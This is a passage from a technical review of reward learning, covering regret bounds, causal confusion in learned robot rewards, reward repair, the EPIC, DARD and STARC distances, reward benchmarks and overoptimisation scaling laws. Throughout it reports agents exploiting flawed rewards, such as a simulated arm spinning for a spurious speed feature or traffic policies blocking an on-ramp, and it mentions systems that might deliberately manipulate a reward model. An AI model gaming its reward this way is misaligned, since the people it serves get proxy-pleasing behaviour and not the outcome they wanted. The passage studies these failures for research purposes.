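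Averaging helps because the five networks make different mistakes where they have no data. If their errors in an unvisited cell were independent, averaging would shrink the typical error by a factor of √5, to about 45% of its size. The largest error in the room matters more than the typical one, because an optimiser favours cells whose reward is overestimated. Among 200 cells with independent, normally distributed errors, the largest error is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. Averaging five networks reduces this to about 1.2 of the original standard deviations, which may be too little to make a cell score higher than the inside room.

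Real networks trained on overlapping data share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove. An averaged ensemble also has no more information about the outside room than a single network does. Averaging works here because the comparisons already include a good place for the agent to stay, and the averaged errors are too small to make the agent leave.

The researchers caution that the environments and true rewards in both experiments are simple, and that it is unclear whether the failures in Atari have the same cause. Using ensembles and training the sampler less both helped at this scale, but may not help on larger problems.

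### How low error can go with high regret

A new agent can learn the worst available behaviour from a reward model whose average error is small. In the tipped mug example, suppose the first arm made 1,000 carries. It held the mug level in 999 of them, and the model scores these correctly, giving 2 for going around the laptop and 1 for passing over it. In the remaining carry, the arm held a tipped mug directly over the laptop. The model gives this carry 3, but its true reward is 0.

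The average error is 3 / 1,000, or 0.003. If we draw pairs of carries at random from this arm's behaviour, about one pair in 500 includes a tipped mug, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly. A new policy that maximises the model's score tips the mug over the laptop every time, for a predicted reward of 3 and a true reward of 0. If the arm can earn a true reward of at most 2, the new policy's regret is 2, which is all the reward available.

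We can also work out how low the error would have to be. Let p be the share of the data taken up by the rarest kind of carry, and ε the average error. For a policy to choose the wrong carry, the model must overrate that carry or underrate the best one, and the two errors together must be at least as large as the regret. Each kind of carry makes up at least p of the data, so these errors add at least p × regret to the average. Therefore

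regret ≤ ε / p.

In the example, the bound is 0.003 / 0.001 = 3, and the actual regret is 2. To be sure of a regret below 0.1, we would need an average error below 0.0001. For a given distribution of behaviour that includes everything the new agent might do, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But no single level of error is low enough for all distributions, because p can always be smaller. If tipped mugs never occur in the data, p is zero and the error provides no guarantee.

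This gets worse as the first arm improves, because it tips the mug less often and p falls, so the same average error allows more regret. Collecting more carries from the same arm makes the estimate of ε more reliable but doesn't change p. The problem also grows with the length of the task, because an agent can return to an overrated state repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.1 on every step adds up to 10.

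### Features that happen to go along with success

The tipped mug is an invented case, but Tien and colleagues found the same combination of high accuracy and bad behaviour in simulated robots. They looked for the reasons and call the problem causal confusion, meaning that the model bases its scores on features that accompany good behaviour in the data but don't make it good.

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. To get varied data, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced some of its actions with random ones, varying the share from none to all. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 of the resulting trajectories and labelled each pair using the true reward.

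| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the bad policy trained on it than to the good policy. In Reacher, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The training algorithm had found a policy that scored well under the learned reward, so the fault was in the reward.

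The feeding robot shows how a seemingly harmless dataset can cause this. Successful trajectories bring the spoon to the mouth from in front of the face, and hardly any go behind the head. As long as the spoon stays in front, its signed position relative to the mouth gives the same information as its distance from the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the signed position, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

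**Distractor features.** The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the model could also see distractors such as the joints' angles and speeds. In the training data, high speed was very slightly correlated with high reward, and the policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. A small false weight on speed is enough to cause this. Suppose the model adds 0.01 per unit of speed. If speeds in the training data span 10 units, that changes a score by 0.1 and hardly affects any comparison, but an arm spinning at 500 units collects an extra 5 at every step. When Tien and colleagues removed all the distractors, performance improved drastically, and it fell almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because the model had misused a feature that did matter.

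**Label noise.** Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds of imperfect user. One chose according to the Bradley–Terry model instead of always picking the better trajectory, one gave earlier steps less weight, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Noisy labels left the reward model's accuracy high but made the policies much worse. The Bradley–Terry user mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and the resulting model was at least as accurate on test comparisons as one trained on perfect labels. Increasing the amount of noisy data seemed to make the policies worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed about the same. In the Feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data than the reward learned from perfect labels, but slightly further from it on the states that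 the new policies visited.

**Partial observability.** In another test on the feeding task, the reward model lacked information about the food. The robot trained with it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4.0% of the time. With a reward model that had full information, the success rate was 97.3%, far above the 60.3% in the table, so results on this task vary a lot with the set-up. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, even though the policy had no information about the food. A robot can therefore do the task with limited sensors, as long as the system that computes its reward can detect whether the food has arrived.

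In the Itch Scratching task, more data, a larger network, perfect labels and removing distractors all failed to produce a robot that scratched. The true reward requires the tool to touch the right area, move a certain distance from its last contact and not press too hard. The reward model had enough information to learn this rule but did not. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one feature that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement. This is one reason to teach a reward model its features directly.

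They also tried two remedies during training, and neither worked. When they penalised the policy for leaving the training distribution, the agent exploited the penalty too and did even worse. When they added comparisons of the newest policy's trajectories over 50 rounds, the reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. In Ibarz and colleagues' work, by contrast, agents recovered as new comparisons came in. Each round of the robot experiment added only ten new trajectories to a large existing dataset, which may have been too few to change what the reward model had learned. Online feedback therefore doesn't reliably remove a spurious correlation.

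### Choosing comparisons that separate the features

If the data fit two explanations, it should help to ask about trajectories that distinguish them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tried this with datasets fixed in advance. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six small grid tasks, each with a built-in spurious correlation. In some tasks the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. An expert stops at the goal, so still water is correlated with success. A model that rewards still water gives full reward to an agent that stops anywhere. In other tasks, the key that the agent has to fetch is usually yellow, or the correct door is usually in the upper wall. These correlations hold in 90% of the training cases and disappear in the test. Bad trajectories made up at most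 10% of the data, to imitate settings in which failures are expensive.

Their method, IMPEC (information-guided preference chain), keeps the trajectories in a ranked list. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which holds a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The method has four steps, which it repeats until the budget of questions runs out:

1. Train the network on the comparisons collected so far.
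2. Find the trajectory whose place in the ranking would reduce the uncertainty about the weights the most.
3. Ask the person to compare it with a few trajectories on the list until its place is clear. The network's own estimate narrows down where to start.
4. Add every comparison that follows from that place. If the new trajectory comes fifth, it is worse than the four above it and better than all those below.

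The last step gets more comparisons from each answer. Finding a new item's place in a ranked list of 30 by repeated halving takes about five questions and yields up to 30 comparisons.

IMPEC had a higher average return than standard preference learning on all six tasks, with the same number of questions. On the task with the water glass and a strip of lava, it averaged 17.7 against 8.7, and its results varied much less between runs. But each average came from only five runs, and the statistical evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.01 on one task, between 0.08 and 0.10 on three, and 0.26 and 0.37 on the other two. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times (p = 0.08). When Chen and colleagues removed the ranked list and kept only the choice of informative pairs, the method also failed six times. Standard preference learning became as consistent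 as IMPEC when they gave it ten times as many comparisons.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to noise, and they kept the noise in their experiments low. A single wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place in the ranking, and the method then derives a wrong comparison with every trajectory between that place and the correct one. This could be a serious problem with real people, since Tien and colleagues found that a small share of wrong labels did a lot of damage. IMPEC also chooses only among trajectories already in the dataset. If none of them shows an agent that stops in the wrong place with still water, ranking them can't show that the water is irrelevant.

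### Repairing a hand-written reward

All these methods learn the whole reward from comparisons, so the model has to guess wherever the comparisons are silent. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written by hand and use comparisons only to correct it. They call the hand-written reward a proxy, and their method preference-based reward repair. The repaired reward is

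r(s,a,s′) = r_proxy(s,a,s′) + g(s,a,s′),

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. If the proxy is mostly right, g has to be large only in a few places.

The method also needs a reference policy, which may be mediocre, such as an imitation of existing practice. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current repaired reward, collects trajectories from it and from the reference policy, and asks which of each pair is better. Then it fits g to all the comparisons so far. The quantity it minimises has three parts:

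- the usual Bradley–Terry error of the repaired reward;
- a penalty on g for both trajectories in any pair that the original proxy ranked correctly;
- a penalty on g for the better trajectory in any pair that the proxy ranked wrongly.

The second part penalizes changes to the proxy where it agrees with people. The third applies when the proxy has ranked a pair wrongly. In that case, g could fit the answer by raising the reward of the better trajectory or lowering that of the worse one. Raising the better one would also reward any mistakes the reference policy made in it, so the third part adds a penalty that makes the algorithm lower the worse one instead. Both penalties shrink as comparisons that agree with the proxy accumulate, so the data can eventually outweigh them.

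This procedure collects the evidence that the HalfCheetah reward models lacked. In the usual loop, one policy improves continuously, and the comparisons come from its behaviour as it changes. This procedure instead discards the old policy every round and trains a new one on the current reward. If a new agent would exploit the reward, that round's trajectories are likely to include the exploit alongside ordinary behaviour from the reference policy.

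Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in three realistic simulations with proxies that are known to go wrong, as well as in a small grid world:

| Simulation | What the proxy leaves out or misjudges | What a policy trained on the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic: self-driving cars merge onto a highway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp so that cars already on the highway go faster |
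| Glucose: insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Pandemic: level of lockdown | Omits the political cost of restrictions | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |

Within the budgets tested, the repaired rewards produced policies that matched or beat those of every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. These policies also beat the reference policy in every simulation. After two rounds of repair, the method was well ahead of all the alternatives in every simulation except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. In traffic, the method never beat all the alternatives by a statistically significant margin. Each result is an average over three runs.

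The grid world helps explain why other methods struggled. A robot has to water all the tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered. A method from Cao and colleagues also corrects a proxy, but compares only trajectories from the policy that the proxy produces. These trajectories all headed for the sprinkler, so the comparisons favoured those that passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raised the reward along that route, and the robot never explored the rest of the garden. When the reward model was instead learned from scratch, 1,800 comparisons taught it that visits to tomatoes are good, but not that only the first visit to each one counts, so the robot stayed at a single tomato.

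Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a modest guarantee. Suppose people compare trajectories by how much reward each loses relative to the best policy, and do so without error. Then once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The repaired reward is consistent with every comparison between the two policies, and the trained policy is optimal under that reward, so people cannot have favoured the reference policy in any comparison. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor, and the assumption about people is demanding.

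A program supplied all the comparisons, with some noise. Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic, 1,521 in glucose and 6,241 in the pandemic simulation, and most were between whole trajectories. A person who needed only five seconds per comparison would take almost nine hours to finish one round of the pandemic task, and judging the full history of a lockdown surely takes longer than judging a two-second clip.

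The relearning results are better than those for HalfCheetah. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the repaired rewards reliably trained new policies with different random seeds. This is a fairly mild test because the algorithm and the environment stay the same. When they continued training for longer than they had during the repair, the policies in traffic and the pandemic simulation stayed as good or improved, but performance in glucose eventually deteriorated. The glucose comparisons came from policies with limited training, and longer training probably reached behaviour that none of those policies had tried.

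## How can one test whether a reward model will transfer?

The relearning experiments suggest testing a reward model by training a new policy on it and measuring the policy's true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it can reject a good reward model or pass a bad one. A good model fails the test if the training algorithm doesn't find the behaviour that scores best. To see how a bad one can pass, suppose a person wants the mug on a coaster, would accept the bare table and would hate to find it on the laptop, but the reward model ranks the laptop above the table. The new policy uses the coaster, so the test doesn't reveal the wrong ranking. If someone later puts the coaster in the dishwasher, the arm sets the mug on the laptop.

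Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons would catch this mistake if some of them compare the table with the laptop. But this test covers only behaviour in the data, and it gave almost no warning of the tipped mug. Two other tests also don't require training a policy. One computes a distance between the learned reward and the true one, and the other searches for the parts of the input that change the model's output.

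| Test | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Little computation, some human answers | Errors on behaviour outside the data |
| Distance between reward functions | Seconds to hours of computation, and a true reward to compare with | Errors on transitions that are rare in the test sample |
| Inspection of the model | A skilled person's time | Whether an odd rule will lead to bad behaviour |
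| Training a new policy | A full run of reinforcement learning, and a way to score the result | Errors that this policy never meets in this environment |

### The EPIC distance

Squared error is a poor way to compare two reward functions, because shaping and rescaling can change every reward value without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

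Its first step, canonicalisation, turns each reward into a standard form without shaping:

C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γE[r(s′,A,S′)] − E[r(s,A,S′)] − γE[r(S,A,S′)].

Here S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action, all drawn from distributions that the tester chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every transition out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward of those transitions cancels the change. The term with s′ likewise cancels changes to the potential of s′, the state where the transition ends, and the last term removes any constant.

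The second step takes a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over it. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Suppose the mug is either in a tray or on a coaster. At each step the arm leaves it in place or moves it to the other location. The true reward is 1 whenever the mug ends the step on the coaster. The learned reward is 10 for moving it onto the coaster, −10 for taking it off and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.9, with equal weight on all states and transitions.

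| What happens to the mug | True reward | Learned reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the tray | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Moves from tray to coaster | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Moves from coaster to tray | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Stays on the coaster | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average squared error between the two rewards is (0 + 81 + 100 + 1) / 4 = 45.5, which is large for a true reward that is never above 1. The learned reward averages 5 for transitions that start in the tray, −5 for those that start on the coaster and 0 overall. Its canonical value in the second row is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The true reward averages 0.5 from either starting place, so its canonical value in the same row is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The two canonical forms agree in every row, so ρ is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Doubling the learned reward would double its canonical form and leave the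 distance at 0.

Squared error can also be tiny when two rewards are opposites. If one gives 0.01 for ending on the coaster and the other gives −0.01, their average squared error is 0.0002 and their EPIC distance is 1.

When both rewards depend only on the next state, canonicalisation only subtracts a constant, so the distance can be computed directly from the correlation of the raw rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare true rewards with a reward model built on CLIP, a network that matches images to text.

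### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from following the learned reward's best policy is at most

16 × K × ‖r‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where ‖r‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy visits a transition more often than the coverage distribution includes it. It has the same role as 1/p in the bound for the tipped mug. The bound holds under any dynamics, including those of environments that played no part in training, but K has to account for the policies there.

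The bound is numerically loose. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 160 before including K, which could be as high as 49² × 4 = 9,604 for a uniform coverage distribution over 49 states and four actions. The practical case for EPIC therefore rests more on experiments than on the bound.

Gleave and colleagues ran their test in a maze where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from artificial data and measured their distances to the true reward under three coverage distributions. Then they trained new policies, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a deliberately misleading reward by hand, called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

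| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
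| Mirage | 0.017 | below 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Policies trained on the true reward returned −5.2 and −6.6. For the four learned rewards, the distance separates the good from the bad whichever coverage distribution we use. This holds even when the wall is moved, although the distance was measured only in the original maze. The two policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards returned −5.4 and −5.1, so their behaviour gave no sign of a problem with the rewards.

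The distance fails to detect Mirage's flaw in two of the three columns. Random actions rarely take the point to the remote spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so transitions near it barely affect the distance. The mixture does cover that area, because the expert's actions get the point around the wall and the random ones make it stray. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions for this reason, but that advice helps less when nobody knows which transitions a future policy will visit.

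The other obstacle is that engineers rarely have the true reward outside a benchmark. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large human dataset, or comparing many learned rewards and trusting the biggest cluster. I would put little weight on a cluster whose members learned from similar data, because they may share the same mistake. For example, two models that both reward the spoon for going past the mouth could end up in the same cluster.

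### Leaving out impossible transitions

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it evaluates the learned reward on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward wasn't trained on such transitions, so its output for them is arbitrary, and that noise enters the canonical form.

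Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to predict where random actions would lead from s and from s′. It averages the reward over those predicted transitions and then computes the same Pearson distance. One of its averages still pairs states that don't quite follow from each other, but those states are at least close together.

EPIC and DARD gave very different results in a simulation where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. Policies trained on a reward learned by regression had a return of 12.0, the same as policies trained on a correct, shaped version of the true reward. Using random actions for coverage, EPIC put the learned reward at a distance of 0.690 from the true one, hardly closer than an unrelated reward, while DARD put it at 0.028. In Reacher, the two-jointed arm, EPIC wrongly placed a reward learned from comparisons (0.165)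 slightly closer to the truth than one learned by regression (0.182), though the policies trained on them returned 32.8 and 82.3 respectively. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050.

Those two DARD values are close together, even though the policies are very different. In the bouncing-balls task, a reward at a distance of 0.110 trained a policy almost as good as the others. A DARD distance can therefore rank rewards within one task, but 0.06 can't serve as a general threshold across tasks. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works badly when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then hides the differences. This happens, for example, when a robot moves in very small steps and is rewarded according to its distance from a goal. DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay about the same, so it gives up the robustness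 to new dynamics that EPIC's strange transitions were meant to provide.

### Bounds in both directions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, including Gleave, criticise both distances in *STARC* (2023). DARD has no proven bound on regret. EPIC's bound grows with the size of the reward function, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same reward. Skalse and colleagues prefer to measure regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. For example, a loss of 1 is close to the worst possible result if that gap is 1.1. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way.

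Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One version has the canonical form

C(s,a,s′) = E[r(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's dynamics and V(s) is the discounted reward that some fixed policy, such as random actions, would collect from s onwards. Averaging over S′ removes the redistribution and V removes the shaping. The method then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are.

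Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, using one reward in place of another to choose between any two policies causes regret of at most a constant times the STARC distance between the rewards. Here, regret is measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They also prove that for some pair of policies, the regret is at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other distance with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

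Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If an agent lands in a random state whatever it does, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero. STARC can give a lower bound because it is computed for one environment's dynamics. In the button example, the STARC distance between the true and learned rewards is zero while the button works, because no policy can reach a case where they differ. To measure the difference when the button is dead, one has to recompute the distance with the new dynamics. EPIC's standard form includes the press that leaves the door shut, so EPIC can detect the difference while the button still works.

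Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC above. Choosing a different measure of size and distance raised STARC's figure to 0.873. Distances are harder to measure in large environments, because the tester has to estimate everything from samples. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates still put the rewards they tried in the right order.

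Sampling also brings back the coverage problem. The proofs for STARC cover every transition in the environment, but an estimate from samples will miss Mirage's remote spot as easily as EPIC does if none of the samples come from there.

### Inspecting what a reward model depends on

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried a test that needs neither a true reward nor a new policy. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the reward model's output responds to each part of an image. For small grid worlds, they used the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel. For Atari games, they blurred one region at a time and recorded how the output changed. They used the maps to form a hypothesis about the model's rule, then checked it with hand-made images.

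In one grid world, a goal block appears in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it. The correct rule uses an image from before the move to locate the goal and one from after the move to check whether the agent reached it. The learned reward responded almost entirely to the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. When they deleted the goal from the image, the output was close to 1 although the agent had not reached a goal. With many goal blocks in view, the output was negative even when the agent covered one.

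With goals in both corners, a new policy trained on this reward model did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. The model's outputs were wrong, about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise, but reaching a goal still scored highest because it hid one of the two blocks.

The same rule would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The agent would go straight to that object and earn no true reward. Michaud and colleagues describe this case only as a thought experiment, but the failure follows directly from the rule they found. An engineer who knows the rule can predict which changes to the environment are dangerous, but could not do so from a good result in the two-goal world alone.

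The Atari results are harder to interpret. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out blocks, the reward model's output depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display, because the display changes at the moment of reward. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help. Hiding the score left the Breakout model's output unchanged but made the Seaquest model's output noisy.

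| Game | Score display | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

With the score hidden, the Seaquest model still trained a policy that earned 58% as much as one trained on the true reward, up from 41% with the score visible. The Breakout model seemed to use the right information, but its policies earned only 39% with the score hidden and 35% with it visible. Saliency correctly identified what each model's output depended on, but it did not predict which model would train the better policy.

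Michaud and colleagues explain that such methods treat all changes in output alike. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the outputs greatly but doesn't affect the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly but lead to a very different best policy. They suggest that inspecting reward models requires a measure of difference closer to EPIC's.

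### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Most tests of reward models for language models measure held-out accuracy on a public benchmark. *RewardBench* (2024) established the usual format, in which each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model should score the better answer higher. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a rival benchmark called PPE, found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

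Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and checked it against two uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that models have already trained on them. In most sections the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses the benchmark to test AI judges.

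The easier of the two uses is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers to each question, here 16, and the reward model selects one. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model. Malik and colleagues used it because stronger models got too many of their 16 answers right for the reward model's selection to matter much.

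The other use is training. They started from the same Tulu model and trained it with 17 different reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
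| 3 built on Tulu and made bad on purpose, with reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with prompts from a different source | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models with the best benchmark scores were also the best at selecting answers, but they hardly improved the policy. They differ from the others in their base model, the language model that an engineer turns into a reward model. The mismatch is small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same original Llama model and differ only in their later training. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the result.

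Calculated from the scores that Malik and colleagues list, the correlation between scores on the benchmark and PPO results is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.72 without the three that they sabotaged. The correlation therefore depends almost entirely on which reward models are included, and someone could report a high one by adding a few that nobody would use. For these 17 models, scores on RewardBench, PPE and a fourth benchmark, RM-Bench, also correlated with best-of-16 results but predicted PPO results poorly.

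The base model also affects which answers a reward model favours. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each reward model tended to rank its own base model's answers somewhat higher than the others did. It isn't clear how much this contributes to the poor PPO results. The Llama-based reward models were very good at judging Tulu's answers in the best-of-16 test, so unfamiliar text alone can't explain those results. I suspect the trouble starts when PPO moves the policy away from its original answers, which best-of-16 never does.

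Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues (2025), who found that the spread of scores a reward model gives to a policy's answers affects training too. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but scores them almost equally, the policy has little to learn from.

RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and it reliably identifies very bad models. For training, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top-ranked model's data and settings to a base model from the same family as the policy, rather than downloading the top-ranked model itself.

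## How well do reward models built on large pretrained models judge new agents?

Engineers turn a pretrained language model into a reward model by giving it a head that outputs a single number and training it on comparisons. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋)),

where σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model. Scores of 2 and 1, which again give the person's choice a probability of 0.73, produce a loss of 0.31. A training step pushes the two scores apart with a force proportional to the remaining doubt, here 0.27. The step usually changes the pretrained encoder as well as the head.

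The pretrained encoder may already have features such as correctness and politeness, so that people's comparisons of answers only need to set the weights on those features. Those weights might then hold for answers by any author. But the compared answers usually come from one policy at one time, and the policy changes as it trains on the reward. If longer answers were always better in the original data, for example, the reward model would learn to favour length, and the policy would eventually write answers far longer than any that people compared.

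Researchers measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the original one. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. In best-of-n sampling from the original policy, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, because each step starts from the previous step's policy.

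### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of what happens as the policy drifts. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

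The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, with a gain of 1.25. Reaching that peak means choosing from about 1,400 answers. The whole gain disappears at d = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion answers. The number of answers required therefore limits how far best-of-n can go, a limit that reinforcement learning lacks. In the reinforcement learning runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

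Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens. Random error in the proxy can't explain it. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, an answer that the proxy puts 2 points above average would have an expected gold score 1 point above average. A higher proxy score would still mean a better answer on average. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness.

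More data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a better level and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The more capable policy therefore did not exploit the reward model sooner. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from only two policies, both small and old by current standards. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. Their gold model also leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what those people want.

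The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula.

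### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

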